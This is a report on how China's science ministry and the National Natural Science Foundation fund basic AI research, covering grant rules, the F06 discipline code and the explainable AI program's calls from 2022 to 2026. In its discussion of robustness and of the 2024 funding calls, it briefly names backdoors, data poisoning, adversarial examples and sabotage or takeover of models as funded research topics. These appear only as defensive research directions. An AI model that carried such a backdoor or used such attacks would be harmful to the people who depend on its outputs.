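# China's Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Natural Science Foundation and funding for basic AI research

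## What the foundation is and what its transfer to the ministry changed

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the country's main funder of basic research. It awards grants in the natural sciences, engineering, medicine and management, and treats artificial intelligence as a discipline with its own application code, F06. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) has administered NSFC since 2018. The ministry's ability to steer basic AI research therefore depends partly on what powers this role gives it, and most of the rules that define those powers predate the transfer.

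In the early 1980s, 89 members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote to the Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, according to NSFC's 2026 budget. They proposed a national fund for natural science that would draw on successful foreign experience. No country is named in NSFC's account, but the closest counterpart is the US National Science Foundation, which also gives public money to researchers after peer review. The proposal led to NSFC, which opened on 14 February 1986 as an institution directly under the State Council. Its yearly budget grew from RMB 80 million in 1986 to RMB 31.11 billion in 2019, according to NSFC's English self-description. In 2025 it supported 58,800 projects with RMB 37.07 billion, about $5.4 billion, as Li (2026) reported in *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding*.

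Nearly all of the government's share comes from the central budget. Researchers apply through a host institution, usually a university or research institute, that has registered with NSFC and is responsible for the project and its money. In 2023 NSFC received almost 317,000 applications, and about 2,400 host institutions took part in the main round (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2024, in NSFC's own journal). For most grant types, NSFC publishes its program guides in January each year, closes applications on 20 March, reviews them from April to July and approves grants in August.

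The General Program, NSFC's oldest grant type, supports researchers on topics they choose themselves, usually for four years. According to its accounts for 2024, NSFC funded 20,758 of 177,982 General Program applications, a success rate of 11.7%, with average direct costs of RMB 488,300 per project. The Department of Information Sciences, which handles AI, funded 2,203 of 18,650 applications. NSFC acknowledges in the same accounts that its success rates have been falling and are low compared with those of most developed countries. Applicants must also label each General Program proposal as free exploration or as goal-oriented basic research, so a researcher can choose a topic and still aim at a need that somebody else has defined. In 2024, 61.5% chose the goal-oriented label.

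### The transfer of 2018

The transfer was part of a much larger reshuffle. State Councillor Wang Yong presented China's legislature, the National People's Congress, with a plan to reorganize the State Council, and the legislature approved it on 17 March 2018. Four days later the Party leadership published its wider *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Institutions* (深化党和国家机构改革方案, 2018), whose general aims were to strengthen Party leadership and divide work among agencies more efficiently.

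Wang said that putting several agencies under the ministry would "boost innovation, optimise the allocation of science and technology resources" and bring together high-level talent. Officials added that a single ministry could support research from fundamental work through to industrial use. That March, University World News reported these reasons and academics' fears for small projects outside government priorities in *China Science ministry expands power over research funding*. The site Otras Voces en Educación reposted the article.

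A State Council circular formalized the transfer on 13 July. It placed three institutions that had been directly under the State Council under ministries: NSFC under MOST, the China Earthquake Administration under the Ministry of Emergency Management, and the National Council for Social Security Fund under the Ministry of Finance. Because NSFC was only one of the three, the circular is weak evidence that the government had a special plan for basic research.

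NSFC also kept its own name, science departments and budget, so the transfer was not a merger. By contrast, MOST fully took over the work of recruiting foreign experts, and the ministry also used the name of the State Administration of Foreign Experts Affairs. NSFC is a "public institution" (事业单位), a legal form for bodies that government departments create and lead to provide services. Such bodies are not government agencies and their employees are not civil servants, according to a translator's note in *National Natural Science Foundation of China 2019 Annual Budget*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In the 2026 budget tables, NSFC still lists itself, under its own department code, as the authority in charge of the fund.

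NSFC also writes the rules for its grants. It passed the latest *Measures for the Administration of General Program Projects* (国家自然科学基金面上项目管理办法, 2026) at its own executive meeting in December 2025. Under these rules, NSFC alone sets the application requirements, organizes review and approves projects.

### What the ministry may do

Article 6 of the State Council's *Regulations on the National Natural Science Fund* (国家自然科学基金条例, 2024), in force since 1 January 2025, divides powers over the fund between NSFC and MOST. NSFC manages the fund, designs its programs, and runs review, approval and supervision. MOST has three powers over the fund's work: macro-management, coordination, and supervision and inspection. The regulations do not define "macro-management", but the official text of the 2023 reorganization, which People's Daily published as *Rebuilding the Ministry of Science and Technology*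 (重新组建科学技术部, 2023), describes the ministry's macro-management duties. These include strategic planning, reform of the research system, allocation of resources, policy and regulation, and checking that others carry out their tasks, but not choosing individual research projects.

NSFC is "administered by the ministry" in the sense that it is a separate institution that now answers to MOST instead of directly to the State Council. MOST handles planning, coordination and inspection for the fund as a whole, and NSFC decides which proposals receive money.

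Most of the ministry's authority over the fund predates the transfer. Article 6 of the State Council's original 2007 regulations already gave the science ministry macro-management and coordination of the fund. NSFC then still reported directly to the State Council, and the 2018 transfer changed that reporting line. The State Council added the power of supervision and inspection only when it revised the regulations in November 2024. The British Council's *China revises national research funding regulations* describes this as the first major revision since 2007. The State Council also added an article that puts the fund's work under the centralized leadership of the Party, and it directed that work toward the frontiers of science, the economy, major national needs, and people's lives and health.

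The tasks that matter to a researcher divide as follows.

| Task | Who holds it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting national policy on basic research | MOST, with NSFC's help | MOST also keeps general responsibility for basic research |
| Writing the fund's development plan and yearly program guides | NSFC | It must follow national plans, consult universities, companies and state bodies, and have experts assess the drafts |
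| Choosing reviewers | NSFC | At least three, at random from a pool of experts, for the written stage; a panel then meets and votes |
| Approving grants | NSFC | It may not reject reviewers' opinions because it holds a different academic view |
| Appointing NSFC's leaders | No rule in the regulations | |
| Evaluating the fund | Ministry of Finance, and NSFC itself | MOST takes part and may inspect; state auditors check the money |

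MOST has the most influence at the stage shown in the second row. Under Article 8, NSFC must base its development plan and its program guides on the national plans for the economy and for science and technology. Because MOST takes part in strategic planning, it can influence which fields NSFC names as priorities before anyone submits a proposal. It has almost no formal role once proposals arrive. Under an exception in Article 15, NSFC may drop either the written review or the panel for proposals that arise outside the normal schedule from special national needs. The regulations do not specify who may declare such a need.

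The regulations do not specify whether the ministry or the cabinet chooses NSFC's director. This also matters, because a ministry that chose the director would have influence that no rule about reviewers could offset, while a director chosen by the cabinet would have some standing to oppose the ministry.

NSFC says it came under MOST's management in 2018 "but kept its due independence in operation". This is accurate for the selection of grants, which the regulations assign to NSFC alone. That assignment is what protects NSFC from the ministry, but it is weaker legal protection than the quoted phrase suggests. The articles that forbid interference with reviewers apply to NSFC's staff, applicants and the reviewers themselves, and no article expressly forbids the ministry to intervene.

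NSFC must also help MOST draft the nation's guidelines, policies and plans for basic research. This duty was long part of NSFC's work, so it isn't necessarily a sign of subordination. In its accounts for 2018, NSFC described the duty as working with "the national science and technology administrative department"; by its accounts for 2020, it named MOST, which was the same ministry. NSFC takes its priorities from national plans, but its staff and the scientists they consult also help write those plans. When a research topic appears in both a MOST plan and an NSFC guide, the overlap alone doesn't show which body thought of it.

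### The reorganization of 2023

Five years later, the ministry itself lost authority. State Councillor Xiao Jie presented the new plan to the legislature in March 2023. His *Explanation of the State Council Institutional Reform Plan* (关于国务院机构改革方案的说明, 2023) cited international competition in technology and attempts from abroad to contain China, and called for more centralized Party leadership of science and better coordination of work on key technologies. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) identifies the creation of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body, and the restructuring of MOST as the two most important measures. According to *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (Qian, 2023), the commission reports to the Politburo, has jurisdiction over MOST and has been the highest authority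 on science policy since March 2023.

MOST lost several responsibilities under the *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*. Its work on rural science went to the agriculture ministry, its high-technology industry policy and science parks to the industry ministry, and its recruitment of foreign experts to the labor ministry. CSET calls the ministry "weakened" in the introduction to its translation of the plan. MOST kept basic research, and the plan confirmed that it would still administer NSFC.

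There are now two levels above NSFC: MOST and the Central Science and Technology Commission. In the opening of its notice on applications for 2026 (关于2026年度国家自然科学基金项目申请与结题等有关事项的通告), NSFC describes itself as working under the commission's leadership and does not mention MOST. That language is ceremonial, and the ministry keeps its powers under the regulations. Still, attributing a national priority to "the ministry" is less precise than it was in 2018.

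The reorganization also moved two centers from MOST to NSFC: the Administrative Center for China's Agenda 21 and the High Technology Research and Development Center. Both help manage state research programs, especially the National Key R&D Program, which funds large projects toward goals the government sets. NSFC's 2024 accounts cover six units: NSFC itself, these two centers, and three smaller ones for office services, science communication and Sino-German cooperation.

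NSFC's income rose by 65.7% in 2024, from RMB 38.2 billion to RMB 63.3 billion, and NSFC attributes the rise mainly to the transfer of budgets for the incoming units. The natural science fund, from which NSFC pays its own grants, received RMB 36.3 billion from the government that year. The published breakdown does not itemize a further RMB 18.6 billion of the government's science appropriation. This money is probably for the state programs, because the unitemized amount falls to RMB 3.5 billion in the 2026 budget, and NSFC attributes that year's fall in its appropriation to lower spending on major science and technology projects.

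On 4 November 2026 NSFC issued application guides for five "key special projects" (重点专项). These very probably belong to the National Key R&D Program, although the notice as carried by Sina Tech does not name the projects or the program (*NSFC Issues 2026 Application Guides for Five Key Special Projects*, 基金委发布5个重点专项2026年度项目申报指南, 2026). The program's thematic divisions are usually called "key special projects". NSFC also addressed the notice to provincial science departments and central ministries, whereas its ordinary grants run through host institutions. And NSFC's 2026 budget includes money for managing Key R&D projects, with tasks such as drafting and publishing application guides.

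Such work differs a great deal from the General Program. One example is a March 2026 call for the national major project on brain science and brain-inspired research, which belongs to a separate set of state programs, the National Science and Technology Major Projects. NSFC is the project's lead responsible body, according to its notice (2026), and it issued the call in line with requirements from MOST and the Ministry of Finance. Applicants had to cover everything that the guide listed under a chosen direction, including its performance targets, and each direction would normally support a single project. Scientists could not propose a different question of their own. NSFC now awards both this kind of grant and grants for topics that researchers choose themselves, so knowing that a call comes from NSFC tells applicants little about how much freedom it allows.

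NSFC's total budget is a poor measure of its support for investigator-led science for the same reason. The 2026 total of RMB 62.9 billion includes money carried over from earlier years and contributions from partners in joint funds. The government's 2026 appropriation is RMB 51.2 billion, 14.9% less than in 2025, but the natural science fund within it rises by 6.1% to RMB 41.9 billion. NSFC also plans about 12,000 additional grants for young researchers, an increase of more than half, according to *China to boost youth science funding by over 50% in 2026* (Li, 2026).

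## How artificial intelligence became a discipline with its own code

Every applicant to NSFC must give the proposal an application code, which assigns it to a discipline. The codes are hierarchical. In the 2018 list, F stands for the Department of Information Sciences, F06 for artificial intelligence, F0602 for machine learning, and F060208 for the theory and methods of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. In its 2018 program guide, NSFC asked applicants to choose a code from the most specific level where possible. Applicants can give two codes. NSFC uses the first to assign the proposal to a division and select reviewers, and treats the second as a supplement.

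Applicants in information sciences must also pick a research direction and keywords that belong to the code. *项目计算机辅助受理的申请代码与研究方向* (Song, Tang et al., 2018) describes how one division uses these choices to handle proposals with computer assistance, and tabulates the main mistakes applicants made between 2014 and 2017.

The code also largely determines which proposals compete with each other, and people judge a field by statistics grouped by code. In *2018年度国家自然科学基金委信息科学部一处项目申请与资助情况及其问题分析*, Bian, Zhu and colleagues counted applications and grants in the 2018 electronics round by the codes that applicants had chosen. A subject without its own code is hard to count this way because its grants are scattered among other fields' totals.

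Codes also have some effect on funding. According to its accounts for 2024, NSFC usually sets the General Program's budget with a formula based on each department's applications and success rate in the previous year. It also aims to award new General Program grants under at least 90% of codes, and in 2024 it reached 96% of second-level codes. A subject with its own second-level code is therefore very likely to receive at least one grant a year.

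Sometimes NSFC specifies which code applicants must use. In 2020 it issued a call on artificial intelligence for complex objects, to fund up to ten projects at no more than RMB 1 million a year each. Applicants had to enter F0601 or F0602 as their first code and could choose a second to suit their own field. A physicist or biologist could apply, but the proposal would go to NSFC's AI staff.

### One proposal under three codes

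In a hypothetical proposal from the 2018 round, a university researcher wants to find out why a trained neural network classifies medical images as it does. None of the AI codes in the 2018 list mentions explanation, so she chooses F060208, deep learning, and her university submits the proposal by 20 March. It goes to the Department of Information Sciences' Division III, which then handled both AI and automation. The reviewers probably work on machine learning and will ask whether her method reveals anything general about neural networks. Many of her competitors are proposing new learning algorithms. After the usual two stages of review, NSFC announces its decision in August.

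If she files under computer science (F02), the proposal goes to Division II, where F020508 (visualization and visual analytics) is a plausible code. Reviewers under that code would probably care more about whether doctors can read and use the explanations, so it would help her to rewrite the proposal around how the explanations are displayed.

Under automation (F03), the proposal stays in Division III, but different reviewers read it. The automation codes include a branch for "AI-driven automation" (F0310), with topics such as predicting abnormal conditions in industrial processes and correcting them automatically. Medical images fit badly here. She would have a better chance with a different project, such as explaining a network that raises alarms in a chemical plant.

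The choice of code would hardly change an applicant's average odds. In 2017, the last round before F06 existed, General Program success rates in the department's twelve fields ranged only from 20.75% to 23.49%. The rate was 21.15% for AI and intelligent systems, 21.74% for computer applications and 20.75% for control engineering. But the code does affect how well a particular proposal suits the people who judge it.

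Under the 2018 rules, a researcher could not try all three. She could submit only one General Program proposal a year, and could not send similar content to another department or enter it for another type of grant. Anyone who had failed in the General Program two years in a row had to skip the next year, so a poor choice of code could set her back by more than one round.

### The creation of F06

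On 2 and 3 December 2017, NSFC held a workshop in Changsha on basic AI research and AI in manufacturing. It was the 194th Shuangqing Forum, part of a series in which scientists advise NSFC on what to fund. Fifty-four experts and more than 20 young scholars from 34 universities, institutes and companies attended, according to NSFC's *The 194th Shuangqing Forum Turns Spotlight on Basic Theory and Applications*.

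*Artificial intelligence: review and future opportunities* (2018), by Wu, Yang and colleagues, three of whom worked at NSFC, describes deep learning as a "black box" that depends too much on labeled data, adapts poorly to new surroundings, is easy to attack and gives results that are hard to explain. The paper proposes 19 directions for funding over the next five years. The first five concern the brain and computing modeled on it, and the last four concern manufacturing. Explainability has no direction of its own, but a direction on AI in open and changing environments includes making models easier to understand.

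This forum is unlikely to have led to F06. The preface to the 2018 program guide, which introduced the code, is dated 15 December 2017, only twelve days after the forum ended. F06 was also part of a much larger revision. According to briefing slides on the 2018 round, NSFC changed the codes of five departments at once and completely rewrote those for chemistry, which must have taken longer than twelve days. It is more likely that the forum and F06 both resulted from the national *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017, which Wu and colleagues give as the background to the forum.

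The code also predates NSFC's 2018 transfer to MOST, so MOST cannot have created the discipline as NSFC's administrator. NSFC published the guide at the end of December 2017. The first applicants to use F06 had until 20 March 2018 to apply, three days after the legislature approved the reorganization plan.

NSFC was already funding AI before it created F06. It counted "AI and intelligent systems" as a field within Division III and awarded 163 General Program grants in that field in 2016 and 166 in 2017. It formed the new discipline by moving topics from computer science and automation under one first-level code. Its stated aims were to promote basic AI research, train researchers and receive AI proposals in one place. Automation kept its own branch for AI, so the separation was incomplete.

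The first version of F06 had seven second-level codes and 62 third-level codes.

| Code in 2018 | Subject | Third-level codes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0601 | Foundations of AI | 10 | Neural network theory, game theory in AI |
| F0602 | Machine learning | 8 | Deep learning, reinforcement learning |
| F0603 | Machine perception and pattern recognition | 9 | Image recognition, speech recognition |
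| F0604 | Natural language processing | 8 | Machine translation, dialogue |
| F0605 | Knowledge representation and processing | 7 | Knowledge graphs, causal discovery |
| F0606 | Intelligent systems and applications | 11 | AI chips, evaluation of intelligent systems |
| F0607 | AI inspired by cognition and neuroscience | 9 | Brain-inspired chips, brain-computer interfaces |

The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, doesn't appear in the titles of the seven branches. It appears one level down, in F060610, "basic methods for building *anquan* and trustworthy intelligent systems". Researchers working on AI safety could therefore apply under this code from the first round, though it was one of eleven topics in a branch that also covered chips and autonomous vehicles. The wording doesn't make clear whether NSFC meant accidents, attacks or both.

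This list has since changed. *Review on the Applications and Grants of National Natural Science Foundation*, a December 2020 paper in Acta Automatica Sinica, refers to a "significant reorganization of the code-base in 2020". The 2018 list therefore does not show whether a second-level code names *anquan* today, and the same number may stand for different subjects before and after the reorganization.

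AI has probably also moved to another division. *2018~2023年国家自然科学基金人工智能学科人才项目申请及资助综述* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews grants that support AI researchers' careers, and the NSFC staff who co-wrote it belong to Division II. *2023年度国家自然科学基金计算机科学领域项目资助情况分析及未来方向展望* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a report on computer science grants by several of the same people, also comes from Division II. If AI and computer science now share a division, the invented proposal would stay there under either code, and only the automation code would send it to a different one.

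### Growth since 2018

Because AI has its own first-level code, F06, it can be tracked as a separate field, and NSFC staff regularly publish reviews of it. One of these, *Acceptance and Funding Status of Artificial Intelligence Discipline Projects* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2025), examines how the 2024 reforms changed applications, applicants' ages and the spread of host institutions.

*Data and Research Hotspot Analyses* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025), by much the same team, makes the longest comparison, between 2018 and 2024. It reports that applications in 2024 were "2.06 times higher", grants 1.46 times and total funding 1.55 times. The first figure could mean either 2.06 or 3.06 times as many applications, and the others are ambiguous in the same way. The lower reading is more plausible, because under the higher one AI grants would have multiplied by almost 2.5 in six years, whereas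 General Program grants in information sciences rose only 15% between 2017 and 2024.

On the lower reading, the success rate in 2024 was about 71% of its 2018 level (1.46 ÷ 2.06), and the average grant was about 6% larger (1.55 ÷ 1.46). On the higher reading, the figures are about 80% and 4%. On both readings, AI researchers as a group received more money, but a smaller share of their proposals succeeded.

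There are three reasons not to treat the doubling of applications as a pure measure of interest in AI:

- F06 was new in 2018. Some researchers may have kept to their old codes in computer science or automation that year and switched later, which would count as growth in AI although their work had not changed.
- The recoding of 2020 may have moved topics into or out of the field.
- NSFC changed the rule that made people sit out a year after two failures. This contributed to a 48.77% jump in General Program applications across all fields in 2024 alone, according to its accounts.

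The small rise in the average grant is doubtful too. In the General Program, the average grant for information sciences fell from RMB 595,600 in 2017 to RMB 500,000 in 2024, counting direct costs only. Since 2021, however, NSFC has reported total funding rather than direct costs for early-career and other talent grants. If Xie and colleagues used these figures, the accounting change may explain part or all of the 6% rise.

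Success rates also fell across the information sciences as a whole. NSFC funded 1,912 of 8,867 General Program applications in the field in 2017, or 21.6%. By 2024 applications had more than doubled, and the success rate had fallen to 11.8%. This fall was steeper than the one for F06, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the F06 totals appear to include other types of grant.

AI probably gained a larger share of NSFC's grants. The number of AI grants grew by 46%, while across all fields, General Program grants grew by about 14% between 2017 and 2024 and early-career grants by about 37% between 2017 and 2025.

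The decline in success rates has since reversed for the two largest types of grant. On 26 August 2026 NSFC announced the results of that year's main round, which drew 470,561 applications. It funded 69,563 projects of ten types, with decisions on other types still to come. The number of early-career grants, now called Category C of the youth fund, rose by 12,046, or 50.1%, and the number of General Program grants rose by 3,400, or 14.8%. Both increases were well above the growth in applications. AI researchers very likely shared in the increase, but how much F06 gained is unknown because NSFC did not break the results down by application code.

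### Whether the grants lead research

Xie and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their data. After mining seven years of projects for popular topics, they write that NSFC-funded research reflects the hotspots of science and also has "a leading effect". Popular topics among funded projects are good evidence that the research reflects the hotspots. To establish a leading effect, one would want to check whether topics appeared in grants before they took off in the wider literature, or compare funded researchers with similar applicants who narrowly missed a grant.

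The grants are also likely to follow trends in the field. General Program applicants choose their own topics, and other researchers review their proposals. Both groups read the same journals, so a fashionable topic will turn up in proposals whether or not NSFC has encouraged it.

The 2017 forum offers a small test of NSFC's foresight, though it produced advice and not grants. Its participants identified poor explainability as a weakness of deep learning years before NSFC opened the explainable AI program. They did less well on language, where their proposals concerned grammar, meaning and methods based on stored knowledge. Nothing in the 19 directions anticipated the training of ever larger models on unlabeled text, which soon transformed the field. Few people elsewhere foresaw this either, but a funder that claims to lead should sometimes recognize the largest changes early.

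Xie Guo and Wu Guozheng, the paper's first and corresponding authors, also have an interest in its conclusion. Both work in the NSFC department that awards these grants, and Wu helped write the forum's list of priorities. This is a reason to ask for more evidence before accepting that the grants lead, though it doesn't make their counts unreliable. The claim is most plausible for targeted calls such as the one in 2020, which asked for new AI theories that would be explainable and controllable, because NSFC named the goal before the researchers wrote their proposals.

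## What the programs on explainable and trustworthy AI pay for

NSFC issued a call every year from 2022 to 2026 under its Major Research Program on Explainable and Generalizable Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Methods (the explainable AI program). In each call, NSFC lists the research directions, and applicants design projects within them.

The guides describe the AI that NSFC wants as explainable, generalizable, robust and trustworthy. A method, such as a neural network that looks for cancer in tissue slides, can have one of these qualities and lack the others.

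A neural network is explainable (可解释) if people can understand how it works or why it gave a particular answer, for example which cells led it to report cancer. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026), a notice for the university's researchers, translates the word as "interpretable". NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) includes among its research directions explainable AI that reveals the mechanisms of complex chemical reactions and explainable models that diagnose rare diseases.

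NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* (2022) calls a method generalizable (可通用) if people can use it across different fields and kinds of data. The technique behind the slide reader would then also work on speech or video. One research direction in the guide calls for a single framework that handles at least three kinds of data and needs 10,000 times fewer examples for the same accuracy. Learning theorists instead use the similar word "generalization" (泛化) to mean good performance on new examples of the same task. A translator's note to NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (2023) adds that 通用 also appears in the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence.

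A robust network keeps giving correct answers when its input changes or someone attacks it. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that people notice nothing but the network misreads it; researchers call such an image an adversarial example. An attacker can also poison the training data, or plant a backdoor that makes the network misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears in its input. In 2022 NSFC asked for methods that withstand all three attacks.

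"Trustworthy" (可信) is the most loosely used of the four words. NSFC has applied it to the release of anonymized data, to machine learning on encrypted data and to tests of AI agents. A grant for trustworthy AI may therefore pay for cryptography without making a network's answers more accurate.

*Anquan* can mean either safety or security. Safety research aims to prevent accidents and harm from the AI itself, while security research aims to stop attackers. Some translators print both words, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a translation of a report by a Chinese research academy. Under headings with this word, NSFC has asked for research on privacy, hacking, fairness, copyright and the alignment of AI with human values. Only the full description of a research direction shows which of these it covers.

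### From the 2020 call to the explainable AI program

The 2020 call on AI for complex objects began with a criticism of deep learning. NSFC wrote that the third wave of AI, typified by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, rests on neural networks that people cannot explain. Its proposed remedy was to build knowledge of a physical system into the model from the start, instead of training a network first and trying to explain it afterward. It set out three directions:

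- organize and label data so that they reflect known physical laws
- build learning models from the way parts of a system interact at different scales
- use those models to analyze how the system behaves, including when it changes suddenly

One of NSFC's examples of a national need was the clean and efficient use of coal and oil. Engineers understand single particles of coal in a furnace fairly well, but clusters of particles also affect how the whole furnace burns. NSFC asked for special attention to such intermediate scales. Engineers could explain a model of this kind in terms they already use. The approach suits systems whose physics is partly known, but it is much less clear how it would apply to a language model. If all ten planned projects had received the maximum funding for three years, the call would have cost RMB 30 million.

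That September, three researchers at Tsinghua University published a broader case for combining knowledge with learning, with support from an NSFC grant for international cooperation. In *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward third-generation AI"), Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020) contrast symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules, with neural networks, which learn from data. They argue that each imitates only one side of the human mind, and that researchers must combine the two to get AI that is explainable, robust, *anquan* and trustworthy.

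NSFC later made this combination one of the three core questions of the explainable AI program, which have stayed the same in all five guides:

- What are the basic principles of deep learning?
- How can researchers combine rules with learning to get accurate, explainable and generalizable methods that need little labeled data?
- How can scientists use the new methods to solve complex problems in their own fields?

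The paper may not have influenced NSFC directly, but scientists were discussing the idea, and it had appeared in NSFC's own calls, well before the 2022 guide.

The program also has a political aim, to support China's position in international competition in science and technology. NSFC's Chinese text uses the same phrase for this position, 主导地位, in 2023 as in the other years. Only CSET's English translation changed, from a "leading" position in 2023 to a "dominant" one in 2025.

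The Department of Interdisciplinary Science runs the program, so applicants use its handling code, T01, instead of F06, and can add up to five ordinary codes. An expert steering group advises the program, and the leaders of funded projects must attend a yearly conference. The guides do not list the group's members or give the year the program will end.

### What a theory of deep learning would explain

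The first core question has little to do with explaining decisions to users. NSFC asks for approximation theory, generalization theory and convergence theory, which deal with different sources of error. Learning theorists often separate these sources as follows:

R(f̂) − R(f\*) = [R(f_H) − R(f\*)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_H)] + [R(f̂) − R(f_n)]

R is the average error on new data. f\* is the best possible rule for the task, and f_H is the best rule a given network design can represent. f_n is the network that fits the training data best, and f̂ is the network that training actually produces.

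Suppose the best possible rule misreads 2% of tissue slides, the best network of a certain size misreads 3%, the network of that size that best fits the training slides misreads 6%, and the network the hospital ends up with misreads 7%. The hospital's network is then five percentage points worse than the best possible rule. One point comes from the limits of the design (approximation), three from having too few training slides (generalization), and one from imperfect training (convergence).

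With good theories of all three, the hospital would know whether to pay for a larger network, more slides or a better training method, but a pathologist still wouldn't know why the network flagged one patient's slide. Conversely, a map of the pixels that most influenced one diagnosis doesn't show how often the network is wrong.

In the 2025 guide, NSFC also asks researchers to explain odd behavior that networks show during training. In "grokking", a network suddenly starts to do well on new data long after it has memorized its training data. In "condensation", neurons in the same layer come to act alike. Researchers first observed condensation in two-layer networks and later in Transformers, the design behind most language models, according to *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025).

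When condensation leaves many neurons doing nearly the same job, engineers can merge them to get a smaller network that needs less compute. *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation* (2024) presents a way to do this that detects condensation by measuring how closely the neurons' weights align in direction. The method only works on a network that is already trained, and merging can harm performance if the neurons have not fully condensed. Whether or not NSFC funded these two papers, they are good examples of the theory it wants, because they explain a regularity in how networks learn rather than why a network gives a particular answer.

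*EXGC* (2024), a paper on AI for linked data such as social networks, acknowledges NSFC grant 92270114. NSFC gives numbers that begin with 92 to its major research programs, so the money probably came from the explainable AI program. The paper is about "graph condensation", which means replacing a very large set of linked data with a small artificial one that trains a network almost as well. The researchers used explanation techniques to decide which information to keep, mainly to make training more efficient rather than to help users understand a decision.

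### The guides from 2022 to 2026

The program has three types of project. Cultivation projects are small and exploratory, key support projects build on established results, and integration projects combine several lines of work. The table gives the planned number of projects and the direct costs per project in millions of RMB. The totals are calculated from these figures.

| Year | Cultivation | Key support | Integration | Total | *Anquan* or attacks on AI |
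|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20–25 at 0.8 | 6–8 at 3 | None | 34–44 | A direction on *anquan* and reliable AI |
| 2023 | 25–30 at 0.8 | 6–8 at 3 | None | 38–48 | Attacks, under privacy |
| 2024 | 25 at up to 0.8 | 6 at 3 | None | Up to 38 | A direction on AI *anquan* |
| 2025 | 15 at 0.4 | 6 at 3 | 3 at 8–12 | 48–60 | No direction |
| 2026 | None | 5 at 2 | 4 at 3–5 | 22–30 | Part of a project on world models |

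The sums are small. The grants NSFC plans for 2026 equal less than 0.1% of that year's natural science fund, and NSFC will spread them over three years. In 2022 MOST planned to spend RMB 472 million on 16 tasks in its own AI project, more than ten times what NSFC planned for the explainable AI program that year. One of MOST's tasks concerned legislation for trustworthy AI, according to the ministry's *科技创新2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022).

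NSFC described safety most broadly in 2022, when its research direction covered attacks, privacy, noisy data, data unlike anything in the training set, and decisions based on cause and effect. In 2023 it put adversarial examples and backdoors under privacy-preserving machine learning, along with several kinds of encryption. Researchers could still get funding to study attacks, but projects on unusual data or causal decision-making no longer clearly fit that direction.

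NSFC's 2024 guide again made safety a separate research direction. It covered privacy, adversarial examples, poisoning, backdoors, and ways to interfere with, sabotage or take control of models. NSFC also asked for ways to rate the fairness and reliability of data and models, including large models. Apart from these ratings, most of this is security research. None of it concerns AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

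The 2025 topics closest to safety were detecting data unlike the training set and combining logic with deep learning to make reasoning more reliable. In NSFC's 2026 guide, safety appears only within a large project on world models, which predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Safety in this project mostly means avoiding physical accidents. The work includes planning under limits on risk and mechanisms for safe decisions. The scenes the model generates may break physical constraints, such as those on collisions and conservation of energy, at most 5% of the time. Robots or other agents that use the model must succeed in at least 85% of their tasks.

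The 2026 guide also leans more toward applications, with directions on fusion reactors, aircraft engines, pathology and proteins that survive extreme conditions. The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) reports that Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, interpreted an NSFC call from early 2026, very probably this one, as part of a long-term strategy to embed AI across the sciences.

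NSFC's targets are ambitious for the money. For RMB 3 to 5 million, the pathology team must collect data on 500,000 patients, train a model with at least 30 billion parameters and test the results in 100 medical institutions. The engine team must build at least three prototypes with different levels of thrust. NSFC probably expects the winners to bring their own data, computing power and other funding. That would favor large, established groups and leave little room for newcomers with unusual ideas.

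### The special program of late 2024

In December 2024 NSFC's Department of Information Sciences took applications for a separate program on data science and AI. NSFC planned to spend RMB 35 million in total on 10 to 15 projects running from January 2025 to December 2026. Applicants had to use an application code from computer science or artificial intelligence (F06). In the program guide, NSFC criticizes blind competition over computing power and asks researchers to develop cheaper methods and test them on Chinese hardware and software.

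Four of its twelve directions concerned data and five concerned generative AI. The other three came under the heading "AI governance and *anquan*", though they called for technical work and not for research on laws or institutions:

- **Evaluating AI agents.** Researchers would look for security and privacy risks in the way agents perceive, plan and work together, and build tests for those risks.
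- **Control from within the model.** This included tracing weaknesses to individual neurons, and detecting and correcting abnormal behavior. It also included watermarks that protect the copyright of a model.
- **Generated content and alignment.** NSFC asked for ways to recognize AI-generated material, for research on how to align large models with human values, and for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior.

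The third direction comes closer than anything else in these calls to what researchers elsewhere call AI alignment. But applicants did not have to cover a whole direction, so a team could have won this money for detecting fake images without working on alignment.

The special program had 10 to 15 projects for twelve directions, so NSFC probably funded about three on governance and safety, worth perhaps RMB 6 to 9 million in total. Under the 2024 guide of the explainable AI program, NSFC planned about 25 exploratory grants across eleven directions. An even split would have given safety two or three grants and at most about RMB 2.4 million. The special program therefore probably provided more money for AI safety, though NSFC may not have divided either budget evenly.

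### Why safety left the guides

The 2025 guide dropped the previous year's direction on safety. NSFC published the guide in January 2025, about six weeks after applications for the special program closed. NSFC or its advisers may have lost interest in safety, and there is some evidence for this explanation. The guide still offered about 15 exploratory grants in five directions, and safety could have been one of them. None of the seven directions NSFC chose for integration projects in 2025 and 2026 was mainly about safety either, although earlier projects had produced results that a safety project could build on.

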